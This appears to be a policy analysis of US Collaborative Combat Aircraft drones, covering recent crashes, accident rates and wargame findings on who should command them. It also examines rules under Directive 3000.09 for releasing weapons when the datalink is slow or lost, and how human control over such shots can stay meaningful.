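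Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) notes that the autopilot is part of flight autonomy, not the mission autonomy that other companies supply. This makes the failure more serious in one respect, because flight autonomy backs up mission autonomy but may have no backup itself.

It is not publicly known whether an operator could have saved the aircraft. General Atomics and the Air Force have not said whether anyone saw a warning, how many seconds passed between the first sign of trouble and the impact, or whether the ground station could override the autopilot. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued on the day of the crash, quoted a spokesman as saying that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended". He may have meant only that people were kept out of danger.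 Even a control stick at the ground station might not have helped, because in a fly-by-wire aircraft the pilot's commands normally pass through the same flight-control software.

Onboard flight control therefore removes the hazard of steering over a slow link but introduces the risk of a software error that nobody can correct in time. The same error may exist in every aircraft running that version, whereas a pilot's mistake usually affects only one, but a single correction can fix the whole fleet.

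Col. Helfrich called the episode "failing forward", and it is better to find such a fault in testing than in combat. The number of faults left undetected depends on how thorough the testing is. Defense One's *General Atomics pauses drone wingman flight tests after crash* quotes Rebecca Wasser, a defence analyst at Bloomberg Economics, as saying that the Defense Department had relaxed some of its standards for operational testing.

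### The loss of Russia's S-70

Operators of a combat drone must also plan for losing control of it near an enemy. This may have happened to Russia on 5 October 2024, when an S-70 Okhotnik, a stealthy unmanned jet weighing more than 20 tonnes, came down near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine. The evidence is strong for the crash itself but much weaker for the cause:

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
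| An S-70 crashed in territory held by Ukraine | Photographs of the wreckage | Established |
| It carried a glide bomb | Photograph of what looks like part of one at the crash site | Well supported |
| Another aircraft shot it down | Video of two vapour trails, a fast object and a flash | Well supported |
| That aircraft was a Russian Su-57 fighter | Press reports, but the video is too unclear to identify it | Likely |
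| Russia had lost control of the S-70 | Analysts' inference from the apparent friendly fire | Likely |
| Ukrainian jamming caused the loss of control | Analysts' suggestion | Unproven |

Early accounts were wrong or incomplete. On the day of the crash, ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east* reported a Ukrainian claim to have shot down a Russian fighter. The BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* later reported that neither government had commented officially and that analysts suspected jamming. According to Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, unnamed Russian officials said that the drone had malfunctioned on a test flight and that its escort had shot it down for safety. The bomb suggests a combat mission, but Russia may have been testing the aircraft in combat.

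The cause matters because a better link or lost-link plan might protect against jamming but would do little about a failed flight computer. The Ukrainian aviation expert Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi suggested that the Su-57 may have relayed signals from a ground station to extend the drone's range. If so, a fault in the ground station, the fighter or either link could have cut off control.

If the analysts are right, the escort pilot could still prevent the aircraft's capture when nobody could steer it. A ground controller could not have done that without another armed aircraft nearby. The shootdown only partly succeeded, because Ukrainian investigators soon reached the wreckage.

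### Accident rates and what they leave out

In fiscal year 2023, the Air Force had 2.91 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flying hours for unmanned aircraft and 1.18 for crewed ones, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024). Class A is the most serious category and includes accidents with damage above roughly $2 million. The unmanned rate was about two and a half times the crewed rate, though down from 3.58 in 2016.

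The service did not give its total flying hours, so readers can't tell how many accidents each rate is based on. If the unmanned fleet flew 300,000 hours, a rate of 2.91 per 100,000 hours would mean about nine mishaps. Chance alone could easily produce four to 15 in a year with the same underlying risk, so a change from 3.58 to 2.91 would be weak evidence that flying had become safer.

The comparison also depends on whether mishaps are counted per flight hour or per flight. Suppose that an unmanned aircraft flies for 20 hours at a time and a crewed fighter for two. At the 2023 rates, there would be one serious mishap in about 1,700 unmanned flights and one in about 42,000 crewed flights. The unmanned rate would be 25 times the crewed rate per flight, compared with two and a half times per hour. If most of the risk comes from take-off and landing, the rate per flight is the better guide, and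 a CCA that flies short missions could have far more accidents per hour than an MQ-9.

Neither rate isolates the effect of remote control. Crewed aircraft include large transports with several engines, while an MQ-9 has one. The August 2025 loss of an MQ-9 counts as a mishap, but Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2026) traces it to worn wiring that starved the engine of fuel.

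Investigators also classify human errors with a standard Defense Department list. For four of the accidents described here, they recorded these factors:

| Accident | Human factors recorded |
|---|---|
| MQ-9, 6 May 2017 | Procedure not followed correctly |
| Global Hawk, 21 June 2017 | None |
| Global Hawk, 6 August 2021 | Procedure not followed correctly; necessary action rushed or delayed; wrong choice of action; pressing on beyond reasonable limits |
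| MQ-9, 22 August 2023 | Warning overlooked; aircraft over-controlled |

These seven labels from four accidents are too few and too selectively chosen to show which errors are most common. The labels can also obscure why an error happened. In the May 2017 accident, the board accepted that the pilot had followed the correct steps when first sending the plan, and the screen gave no sign that the plan had not arrived. At Kanoya, the definition of an overlooked warning assumes that the crew understood the warning but gave priority to something else, while the recordings suggest that they did not fully understand it.

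Calculating an error rate for supervised flight requires knowing how often operators faced a problem as well as how often they failed. At least three American unmanned aircraft crashed after losing their links in 2017. Three crashes would be one in 100 lost links if crews had 300 that year, but one in 10,000 if they had 30,000. The accident files include the crashes but not the lost links that ended safely or the faults that operators noticed in time to prevent an accident. Control stations already keep the data logs that investigators use after a crash, and the Air Force could use them to count the flights on which nothing went wrong.

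## What wargames and practitioners say about who should command

Nobody has fought a large war with CCAs, so the evidence on who should command a group of them comes from planning scenarios, wargames and people who have flown fighters or built the software. Most of this evidence is opinion, but it covers problems that tests with one pilot and one aircraft leave out.

### Three places to put the operator

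The operator could sit in a fighter near the CCAs, in a command aircraft or battle-management centre that directs many units, or at a distant ground station. As an illustration, suppose that the fighter is 20 nautical miles from a CCA and the command aircraft is 200:

| | Nearby fighter | Command aircraft or centre | Distant ground station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip latency | 0.25 ms for the radio path, plus processing | 2.5 ms plus processing from an aircraft; satellite delay from a centre on the ground | At least 0.16 s by low-orbit or 0.63 s by geostationary satellite |
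| Exposure to jamming | Lowest, but transmissions may reveal the fighter | Higher, because the signal is weaker | Depends on satellites and relays that an enemy can attack |
| Picture of the fight | Detailed but narrow | Wide | Only what crosses the link |
| Competing work | Flying and fighting | Directing other units | Little, unless the operator has several aircraft |

Between the fighter and the command aircraft, jamming matters far more than delay. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so with similar antennas the CCA receives jamming and commands in this proportion:

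jamming ÷ signal = (jammer power ÷ operator's power) × (operator's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

If a jammer is 100 nautical miles from the CCA and has 100 times the operator's transmitter power, its jamming is 4 times as strong as the fighter's signal but 400 times as strong as the command aircraft's. A radio that can tolerate jamming 100 times as strong as the signal would keep its link to the fighter but lose its link to the command aircraft. A command aircraft can make up part of the difference with a bigger antenna and more power.

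Maj. Gen. Joseph Kunkel, the Air Force's director of force design, made the same argument for a nearby fighter in January 2025. He said an enemy was less likely to cut off a CCA when a crewed aircraft was beside it, though he qualified this with "we think" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*).

However, Lee and Gunzinger (2022) warn in *The Next Frontier* that an enemy could locate a crewed bomber from the commands it sends. A crewed aircraft near the unmanned ones can transmit at lower power, but it is also closer to the enemy's receivers.

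### Matching the commander to the mission

*Cockpit or Command Center?* compares these options most directly. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote it with three US colonels. They imagine a coalition 30 days into a regional war in which neither side controls the air. The coalition's commanders can concentrate on defeating the enemy's air force and air defences, cutting its supply lines, or supporting troops at the front.

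In each campaign, Jensen and the colonels weigh tactical responsiveness against what they call operational effectiveness. Tactical responsiveness means adjusting quickly as an engagement changes. Operational effectiveness means concentrating aircraft from many units on the objective that matters most. Their advice varies even within a campaign:

| Mission | Who should command the CCAs | Main reason |
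|---|---|---|
| Sweeping for enemy fighters, attacking air defences | Pilot in the cockpit | The situation changes suddenly |
| Defending a large area against aircraft and missiles | Command aircraft or ground centre | Ships, ground batteries and aircraft must work together |
| Striking planned supply targets | Command centre | Timing and target choice span many units |
| Searching an area for mobile targets | Pilot in the cockpit | Nobody knows the targets in advance |
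| Supporting troops in contact | Controller with the troops | That person sees the ground battle |

In one example of a fighter sweep, two F-35s fly with four CCAs each and meet more enemy aircraft than expected. The flight leader orders the CCAs to jam and harass the enemy while the F-35s pull back and consult a command post. She picks these tasks from a set that planners prepared in advance, so she doesn't have to compose orders during the fight.

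Another example favours the command post. It learns that enemy fighters are heading for a valuable support aircraft hundreds of miles from the sweep and sends the CCAs there, leaving the F-35s to continue at greater risk. Link delay hardly matters to this order, since flying 300 nautical miles at 450 knots takes 40 minutes. The command post's advantage is that it knows about the threat, while the flight leader may not. But she may be relying on those CCAs, so both need to know in advance who can reassign them and how she will find out.

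The scenario shows this conflict, but nobody played it as a game. Jensen and the colonels reasoned from doctrine and past air campaigns, and they kept the enemy abstract. They also assumed that both sides could still support their forces from space and cyberspace after heavy attacks there. That assumption favours a distant command centre, which would suffer most if long-range links failed. They call for wargames and stressful exercises to test their ideas.

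CSIS paid for the work from general funds, without a direct sponsor, so there is no obvious commercial interest. Jensen also teaches at Marine Corps University and one of the colonels is a Marine, which may help explain why the analysis gives troops on the ground such a large role.

### How independent the aircraft should be

The Mitchell Institute has studied unmanned combat aircraft in a series of workshops and wargames. The institute belongs to the Air & Space Forces Association, which also publishes Air & Space Forces Magazine, so the magazine's coverage of the institute's work isn't independent confirmation.

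Lee and Gunzinger's report describes a three-day workshop with operators, scientists and engineers from the Air Force and industry. Three teams planned bomber attacks on an airbase, missile launchers and warships in a war over Taiwan. Each team designed three types of unmanned aircraft to help and chose how independent they should be:

| Level of autonomy | Designs |
|---|---|
| Continues its mission with a limited set of trusted behaviours if it loses its operator and GPS | 2 |
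| Carries out a task alone after the operator deliberately lets it go | 1 |
| Does so while coordinating with other unmanned aircraft | 6 |

All nine designs could therefore work without a link to a person. The teams wanted fewer transmissions, less work for bomber crews and faster decisions. Links between the unmanned aircraft would still matter for most designs, and the teams wanted those links to be hard to detect.

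The engineers doubted that the necessary software would be ready soon. One participant said "the problem is the autonomy and how do they talk to each other". The workshop's method also made autonomy look cheap. Lee and Gunzinger describe a cost tool based on weight, sensors and payload, and list no charge for autonomy. Teams apparently did not have to give anything up for more capable software, although they did for more range.

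Players in a July 2023 Mitchell wargame gave CCAs an even more independent role. Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman (2024) report in *The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* that all three American teams used large numbers of CCAs early on to disrupt China's air defences. Some carried sensors or weapons, while others served as decoys or jammers. The players also wanted CCAs to work with other unmanned aircraft, not just support crewed ones, though that would require more advanced and expensive autonomy.

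If CCAs fly in ahead of the crewed fighters, the fighter pilot is no longer close by to operate them, so they need a longer link or more capable software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargames Show CCA Could Have Huge Influence in a Pacific War* lists participants from General Atomics and Kratos, which both build unmanned jets. Both companies stood to gain from a finding that the Air Force needs many such aircraft, but they had less obvious reason to prefer a particular location for the operator.

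Kunkel said in 2025 that simple algorithms with "a little bit of AI sprinkled in" had turned out to be enough, but he expected a crewed aircraft nearby to make the difficult decisions. The workshop teams, which wanted advanced autonomy, were designing aircraft to work alone deep inside defended airspace. Both views could be right, because the further away the operator is, the more the software has to do if the link fails.

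*Rebuilding America's Air Force* (Gunzinger and Penney, 2026) is the most recent Mitchell report with findings on command links. In its wargame, two teams defended Taiwan in 2035 with about the same number of fighters but different types. One team had no F-47s, the Air Force's planned next fighter, and fewer B-21 bombers, so it had to attack from further away and rely more on long-range networks. That team failed to stop the invasion, while the other "may have succeeded" by a very thin margin.

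Gunzinger and Penney warn that long-range communications add latency and give the enemy more links to attack. The warning is reasonable, but their wargame does not test it. The losing team had weaker aircraft and also depended more on networks, so the result does not show how much each contributed to the loss. Their report recommends buying at least 300 F-47s and 200 B-21s, which fits the interests of an association devoted to air power. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight* says the roughly 60 participants included industry officials as well as airmen and allies.

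Other Mitchell exercises dealt with different problems. The Mitchell Institute's *Logistics While Under Attack* (2025) covers fuel, munitions and personnel. AFA's *How Big Should the Air Force Be?* reports that a game in June 2026 examined shortages of aircraft and munitions. A more useful game for deciding who should command would give two teams identical aircraft, put each team's operators in a different place and cut the same links for both.

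### Can a pilot treat a CCA as a wingman?

Fighter pilots already command other aircraft without flying them. A flight lead typically directs one or three wingmen, each flying their own aircraft. Penney (2022), a former F-16 pilot, proposes these formations as a starting model for commanding CCAs in *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*.

A flight lead can control a wingman closely or loosely. In what Penney calls directive control, the lead specifies the manoeuvre. For example, if an inexperienced wingman flies too close to an enemy's missiles, the lead says "abort" and the wingman makes a hard 180-degree turn. In descriptive control, the lead states the aim and the wingman decides how to achieve it. Penney wants pilots to be able to switch between the two during a mission.

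Jason Clark, a retired Air Force officer at the defence company Raytheon, described a similar goal to TWZ in October 2022. He wanted a pilot to give mission-level tasks to CCAs the way the lead of a four-aircraft formation deals with three wingmen. His colleague Steve Fino, a former F-15 pilot, thought voice commands would work because tactics manuals define the words pilots use, but he acknowledged that an excited pilot in a dogfight might use the wrong ones.

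Penney also makes the best argument against the comparison. Software is most likely to need close direction in an unfamiliar situation, but the same surprise leaves the pilot with the least time to give it. An experienced wingman can often help at such a moment by suggesting a plan, or by refusing an order and briefly saying why. Engineers would have to build those abilities into a CCA.

A software update can also change how every CCA behaves overnight, while a human wingman's habits change more slowly. Brig. Gen. David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, expects such changes to affect how the service trains pilots, according to *Coming Soon*, a February 2026 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine. In the same article, Lt. Col. Jensen called his unit's early tactics for CCAs "a bunch of whiteboard ideas".

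TWZ reported in 2022 that Lockheed Martin wanted drones to work largely by themselves in the background and involve the pilot only when a tactical question required the pilot's answer. This would save the pilot effort, but only if the software can detect when the pilot's help is needed.

The comparison works better for planning what to do when communications fail. Pilots flying in formation agree in advance on visual signals, such as rocking the wings, and on a timed plan that everyone can follow without a radio. Penney recommends similar arrangements for CCAs. These arrangements require less judgement from the software, though the pilot still has to remember what each aircraft will do.

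### One pilot, four aircraft and too much data

Fino told TWZ that a single pilot had been "essentially controlling" four unmanned aircraft in a combat-relevant mission. He did not name the customer, and the article gives no figures for missed threats, wrong orders or how well the pilot flew. Fino and Clark have relevant flying experience, but they were developing a product for the CCA market. Their report is evidence that a pilot can send orders to four aircraft, but it doesn't show whether the pilot neglects other tasks while doing so.

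Kunkel was also optimistic, saying the Air Force had reduced workload enough for pilots to use CCAs "really, really effectively". He referred to testing and simulations but did not publish the results, which could be much stronger evidence than a developer's account.

Nearly two years later, Lt. Gen. Cropsey was far less confident. He said that CCA operators would need a simple view of a very complex fight, just as a phone is easy to use despite its complicated electronics, and then warned about "drowning people in the data" (Trevithick). Cropsey's office buys the Air Force's equipment, so he had little reason to exaggerate a problem with one of its main programmes. But he was speaking at a simulation and training conference, partly to promote virtual testing, and he cited no measurements.

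The optimists and Cropsey may be describing different kinds of work, since a pilot can find it easy to send four orders but hard to understand four streams of sensor data. If four CCAs each report the same ten aircraft, a display that shows every report gives the pilot 40 tracks, while one that merges them gives ten. But merging can hide a disagreement, for example if three CCAs classify a track as hostile and the fourth as a decoy. Penney therefore wants pilots to be able to check which sensors a merged track came from. That is sensible, but a pilot in a fight will rarely have time to check.

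There is more agreement about the tablet, which is probably a real weakness because both a critic and a developer see it as one. Penney objects that it draws the pilot's eyes away from the main displays, citing the development of the Sidewinder missile. Engineers planned to use a voltmeter to show that the missile had detected its target, but a test pilot objected to looking down at a gauge during an attack, so they replaced it with a sound. Fino, whose team used a tablet, also called it less than ideal, but defended it as quicker to install than new software in the aircraft's own avionics.

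### Where the proposed ratios come from

The ratios that officials and companies have proposed mostly rest on plans and claims, not published measurements of pilots:

| CCAs per crewed fighter | Who proposed it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall, 2023 | Planning assumption for the size of the fleet |
| 3 to 5 | Kendall's original range, as he recalled in 2024 | Planning range |
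| 6 or 7 | Mitchell Institute, 2022 | Recommendation in a policy paper |
| 8 | Lockheed Martin, 2024 and 2025 | Company's claim about the F-35 |

Kendall assumed two CCAs for each of 200 future fighters and 300 F-35s, for a fleet of 1,000. According to Janes' *Aiming high*, he called the number "somewhat arbitrary" and said the ratio would depend on what the technology could support. Janes reported that by September 2024 he was talking about "bigger numbers" than three to five. Kunkel said in January 2025 that ratios were turning out larger than expected, but the Air Force kept the exact figures secret.

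The figure of six or seven comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine, which attributes it to a Mitchell paper from late 2022. The figure of eight comes from Lockheed Martin's calls with investors. In October 2024 the company said it was investing in technology for an F-35 to control up to eight CCAs and planned to bid in the next round of the programme (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lockheed Working on Tech to Integrate F-35 with CCAs*). Three months later, its chief executive said the F-35 could already do this. Lockheed builds the F-35, so it had a clear interest in presenting it as a good control aircraft. Even if the claim about the equipment is accurate, it doesn't show how many CCAs a pilot can command well in a fight.

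These ratios also measure different things. Kendall used his ratio to estimate the size of a whole fleet, in which some aircraft are always under repair or on other missions. Lockheed counted how many CCAs one jet could control at once. For comparison, the earlier calculation of operator capacity gave about five CCAs for patrol tasks but two or three if the aircraft needed frequent corrections.

The number of CCAs assigned to each fighter greatly affects what the Air Force buys. At two per fighter, 1,000 CCAs would equip 500 fighters, but at eight they would equip only 125. Giving all 500 fighters eight each would take 4,000 CCAs. The Air Force could avoid fixing one ratio by letting a command aircraft take over some CCAs when a pilot becomes too busy, if the link to that aircraft still works.

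## Who may release a weapon when the link is slow or lost

U.S. Air Force policy is that a person decides whether a CCA may use a weapon, no matter who commands the aircraft. When a YFQ-44A launched its first missile in July 2026, the service stated that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026) noted that the Air Force had given this assurance before.

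Human control "at all times" is literally impossible over a datalink, because every command arrives late and none arrives during an outage. The statement makes more sense as a rule that only the operator may decide to release a weapon. An aircraft that loses its link would then keep to the operator's last decisions and choose no new targets. That rule is workable, but it doesn't guarantee that the operator can stop a shot after approving it.

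### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapon systems by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It stays in that category even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. Its software may still find, track and identify possible targets and decide when to fire.

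Under these definitions, Gen. White's remark that CCAs can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters" could describe either a semi-autonomous or an autonomous weapon system. The system is semi-autonomous if the pilot's parameters are "that aircraft, within the next 30 seconds", but autonomous if they are "any enemy fighter in this area", because a type of aircraft doesn't count as a specific target group. A particular flight of enemy aircraft does count, so a pilot could approve an attack on a formation of four with one order and let the software divide up the targets.

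The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, and neither did the earlier version, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapon systems before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need. The Air Force's promise about CCAs is therefore stricter than the directive, and the service could drop the promise and still comply if it obtained the approvals.

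One exemption from senior review could apply to CCAs. It lets operator-supervised systems select and attack materiel targets to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, so a CCA could perhaps shoot at a drone attacking it. However, supervision means that an operator can stop the engagement before it does unacceptable damage, which is hard to reconcile with a broken link. The directive also doesn't specify how "materiel" applies to a crewed enemy fighter.

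### Lost communications and the version in force

The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense directive required that, if communications failed or deteriorated, semi-autonomous weapon systems on unmanned platforms be unable to attack any target that an authorised person had not already selected. The 2023 version omits this rule, though it lists "communications degradation" and jamming among the possible causes of failure, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted in comparing the two texts.

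The 2023 version has a broader requirement instead. A weapon system must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from the operator. An aircraft without a link can't request input, so in that case it must stop.

The missing rule matters less because a semi-autonomous system still may not choose new targets, whether or not the link works. An aircraft that began choosing its own targets during an outage would count as an autonomous weapon system and need senior approval. But the old rule was explicit, and testers could check it directly by cutting the link and watching what the aircraft did.

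CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also gave early September as the deadline. No revised version seems to have been published by early December 2026, so the version of 25 January 2023 is presumably still in force, although the department could have issued a new one without publishing it.

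The revision could matter for CCAs. In July 2026, Just Security observed that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use. A CCA could easily become such a weapon. The same radar, missile and software could attack targets whether the pilot or the software had selected them, and the difference might be one setting. Outsiders would have to trust the Air Force to control that setting through every software update.

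CSIS wants the definition to cover any software that selects targets and directs force, as well as the weapon itself. This would be a useful clarification for CCAs, since software on one aircraft might choose targets for several others. In 2023, Breaking Defense still placed the CCA programme in the science and technology phase. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, said the directive doesn't cover that phase. Both designs are now in production, so the programme can no longer be exempted as experimental.

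### One missile shot over a slow link

Suppose that a CCA detects an enemy fighter 30 nautical miles away and the two aircraft are closing at 900 knots, or about 463 metres per second. One-way latency is 0.5 s in each direction. The operator takes 10 s to check the track and approve an attack, and the aircraft needs 2 s to run its checks, open the bay and launch:

| Time | Event | Distance between aircraft |
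|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Radar measures the target's position | 30.0 nautical miles |
| 0.5 s | Track appears on the operator's display | 29.9 |
| 10.5 s | Operator approves the attack | 27.4 |
| 11 s | Approval reaches the CCA | 27.3 |
| 13 s | Missile leaves | 26.8 |

The two link delays total 1 s, during which the aircraft close by 463 m. If they totalled 2 s, the aircraft would close by 926 m. Either distance is less than 2 per cent of the range at launch. The aircraft close by 2.5 nautical miles (4,630 m) during the 10 s the operator spends thinking, so thinking time changes the situation far more than the link delay does.

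The missile then takes about 44 s to reach the target, assuming it averages 900 metres per second and the target keeps approaching at 450 knots. The target's position on the radar is therefore nearly a minute old when the missile arrives, and the link accounts for only 1 s of that. A pilot firing from a cockpit faces almost the same delay between deciding to fire and the missile arriving.

Delay matters more when the operator wants to cancel. Suppose that something happens just before launch that should stop the shot. The news has to reach the operator, who has to react, and the cancellation has to travel back. Events come too late to prevent the launch if they happen within this period before it:

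period too late to cancel = operator's reaction time + round-trip latency

With a reaction time of 1.5 s, the period is 1.5 s for a pilot on board, 2.5 s for a remote operator with a round-trip latency of 1 s, and 3.5 s with a latency of 2 s. If the link fails before the cancellation gets through, the period extends back to before the failure.

Like other detailed orders, approving each shot stops working at close range. If the aircraft are 5 nautical miles apart, they close half that distance in the 10 s the operator needs. The operator would have to approve the target earlier and leave the timing to the software. The directive allows this in a semi-autonomous system.

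### Changes in geometry and changes in the target

In those 13 seconds, mostly the geometry changes. The target gets closer, turns or climbs, and the software recalculates whether the missile can reach it. No operator needs to approve each new bearing. *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) reports that DARPA divides the work in roughly this way. A person may choose and rank the targets and pick the weapon, while the software handles manoeuvres and engagement tactics.

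Other changes can make the attack wrong or unlawful, however good the geometry is:

- **Identity:** another sensor shows that the track is an airliner or a friendly aircraft.
- **Surrender:** the enemy crew signals that it is giving up, perhaps by radio or by lowering the landing gear.
- **Bystanders:** a friendly aircraft flies into the missile's path.
- **Orders:** headquarters calls off the attack or a ceasefire begins.

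Software can detect some of these changes, for instance by comparing the missile's path with the reported positions of friendly aircraft, if those reports still arrive. Surrender is much harder to detect, because radar may not show lowered landing gear and a radio message may reach only the operator. Surrender is rare in air combat, but a rule that works only in common cases could still kill people who have given up.

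The two kinds of change also overlap. A target that crosses a border has only changed position, but attacking it may now be illegal. Software can check a border stored in its map but can't determine whether a government has just given permission to cross it.

How quickly such changes happen matters more than the exact delay. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one occurs at random every 30 minutes on average while an attack is under way. The chance that one has occurred since the operator last had a current picture would be:

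| Age of the picture | Chance of a change |
|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.06% |
| 2 s | 0.1% |
| 1 minute | 3% |
| 10 minutes | 28% |

A second or two of latency hardly affects the risk, but an outage of several minutes affects it greatly. Changes would be more frequent in crowded airspace. A friendly aircraft flying at 250 metres per second could reach the missile's path from 5 nautical miles to one side in 37 seconds.

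### Keeping an approval meaningful

An approval can have an expiry time. In the example above, a limit of 18 s would keep the chance of an important change to about 1 per cent. The time should run from when the sensors recorded the picture the operator saw, so that a delayed approval doesn't count as new when it arrives. If the limit is very short, the operator has to keep renewing the approval and may start doing so without looking.

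Limits on area and target are also useful, but the software must confirm that it is still tracking the same aircraft. If the radar loses contact for 10 s with a target flying at 250 m/s, the target could be anywhere within 2.5 km of its last position. The software could mistake a second aircraft inside that circle for the approved target. It should then request approval again, even if the original approval has not expired.

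Before firing, the aircraft can check the expiry time, the area, the positions of friendly aircraft and whether the track has been continuous. The operator still makes the decision as long as these checks can only prevent a shot. They could also prevent strikes on cancelled targets, like those in the MIT experiment, but only if the aircraft received the cancellation too.

The last safeguard is to hold fire when the link drops, which depends on how the aircraft decides that it has dropped. If the aircraft waits 10 s before starting its lost-link behaviour, it could fire in that time because the operator's cancellation had not reached it. A separate rule for weapons could be stricter, for example by allowing a launch only if a valid message had arrived in the previous 2 s.

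The 2 s rule would delay few launches on a good link. If outages on the link with 95 per cent availability in Pang and colleagues' simulation vary randomly in length and average about one second, the rule would delay about 0.7 per cent of launches. With 50 per cent availability and outages averaging two seconds, it would delay about 18 per cent. Under continuous jamming, it would prevent all launches.

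The Air Force could choose a less strict rule for outages:

| If the link drops, the CCA may | Who selected the target | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Not fire at all | – | An enemy can disarm it by jamming |
| Finish an attack that the operator approved, until the approval expires | Operator | A cancellation may not arrive |
| Fire only to defend itself | Software | It may misread a harmless aircraft as an attacker |
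| Continue to look for targets and attack them | Software | A mistake may go uncorrected for the whole outage |

Finishing an approved attack fits both the Air Force's statement and the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous system. Self-defence and continued attacks differ because the software would select the target, and neither fits the Air Force's promise that only a human operator decides to release a weapon.

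### Does holding fire invite jamming?

The military objection to a hold-fire rule is that an enemy who learns of it has a strong reason to jam the link. CSIS calls dependence on a continuous link the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, and an article in War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly important because US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. The directive reflects a similar concern in its definition of failure, which states that minimising unintended attacks doesn't mean reducing the risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets".

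Despite this strong objection, a CCA that holds fire is still useful. It can keep searching with its sensors, act as a decoy and finish attacks the operator has already approved. Jamming also puts the enemy at risk, because a powerful transmitter reveals its position and becomes a target. A crewed fighter nearby would make the link harder to jam.

Jamming also calls for especial caution because an enemy who can cut the link can choose when to do it, and may combine it with decoys or false signals. The software would then be selecting targets alone just when the enemy was trying hardest to deceive it. Bad advice misled even the pilots in CAE's simulator, who could check the individual sensor readings.

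These replies work well for short outages near a crewed fighter. They are much weaker for a CCA deep in enemy airspace that may have no link for an hour, since its approvals would expire and it would meet targets that nobody had foreseen. If the Air Force wants CCAs to attack such targets, it should put the aircraft through senior review as autonomous weapon systems, because a CCA that fights unsupervised for an hour on one approval is hardly semi-autonomous.

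### Does approval with a poor picture count as human control?

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, compares several terms that armed forces use for the human role. The United States requires appropriate levels of human judgment. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", although its doctrine also mentions "meaningful human control". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care and for clear human responsibility. None of these terms specifies how recent or complete the operator's information must be.

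The US directive comes closest to addressing what the operator sees. It requires displays that help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets, give clear feedback on the system's status and show which actions the system will perform. Asking an operator to approve an unexplained dot on a map would hardly meet the intent of these requirements. But the directive sets no maximum age for a track and no minimum confidence in its identity, so a programme office could interpret it loosely.

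The article in War on the Rocks argues that talk of a "loop" falsely implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack, and that the important human judgment comes before anyone deploys a weapon. The 44-second missile flight above supports the first point. The second is less convincing for an aircraft that can patrol for hours, since a judgment made before take-off can't account for an airliner that appears later.

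*Next in Aerial Autonomous Weapons*, an opinion piece from the Turkish think tank SETA, argues that a person on the loop is still legally and ethically in control because that person can intervene to prevent a mistaken attack. This argument is reasonable while the link works and the operator is paying attention, but it fails during an outage and is weak if the operator cannot see that the target is wrong.

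Humanitarian organisations want tighter limits. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty requiring meaningful human control over the use of force. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, duration, area and scale, together with human supervision that allows timely intervention. An expiry time and a fixed area would partly meet these proposals, but a long link outage would prevent timely intervention.

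Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed in 2015 that meaningful human control requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to know that an attack is lawful. Approving an attack with a poor picture of the situation fails that standard if the missing information is needed to judge whether the attack is lawful. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 2018 that a system must respond to the relevant human reasons for and against acting, and that its actions must be traceable to a person who understands the system and its moral significance. A CCA that can't recognize a surrender fails their first condition, even if a log records who approved the shot.

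The standard Horowitz and Scharre propose seems the most useful for CCAs because it depends on the decision the operator has to make. A track that is five seconds old may be good enough to confirm an attack on an aircraft the operator identified two minutes ago, but it is not good enough to identify the aircraft.

The Air Force could test whether operators catch the software's mistakes by mixing friendly aircraft and decoys into its requests for permission to fire during an exercise. If 10 requests in 100 are for wrong targets, an operator who rejects eight of those is exercising real control, but one who rejects only two is mostly approving whatever the software proposes. Repeating the test with older tracks and longer outages would show when operators stop catching the mistakes.

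### The diplomatic record of 2026

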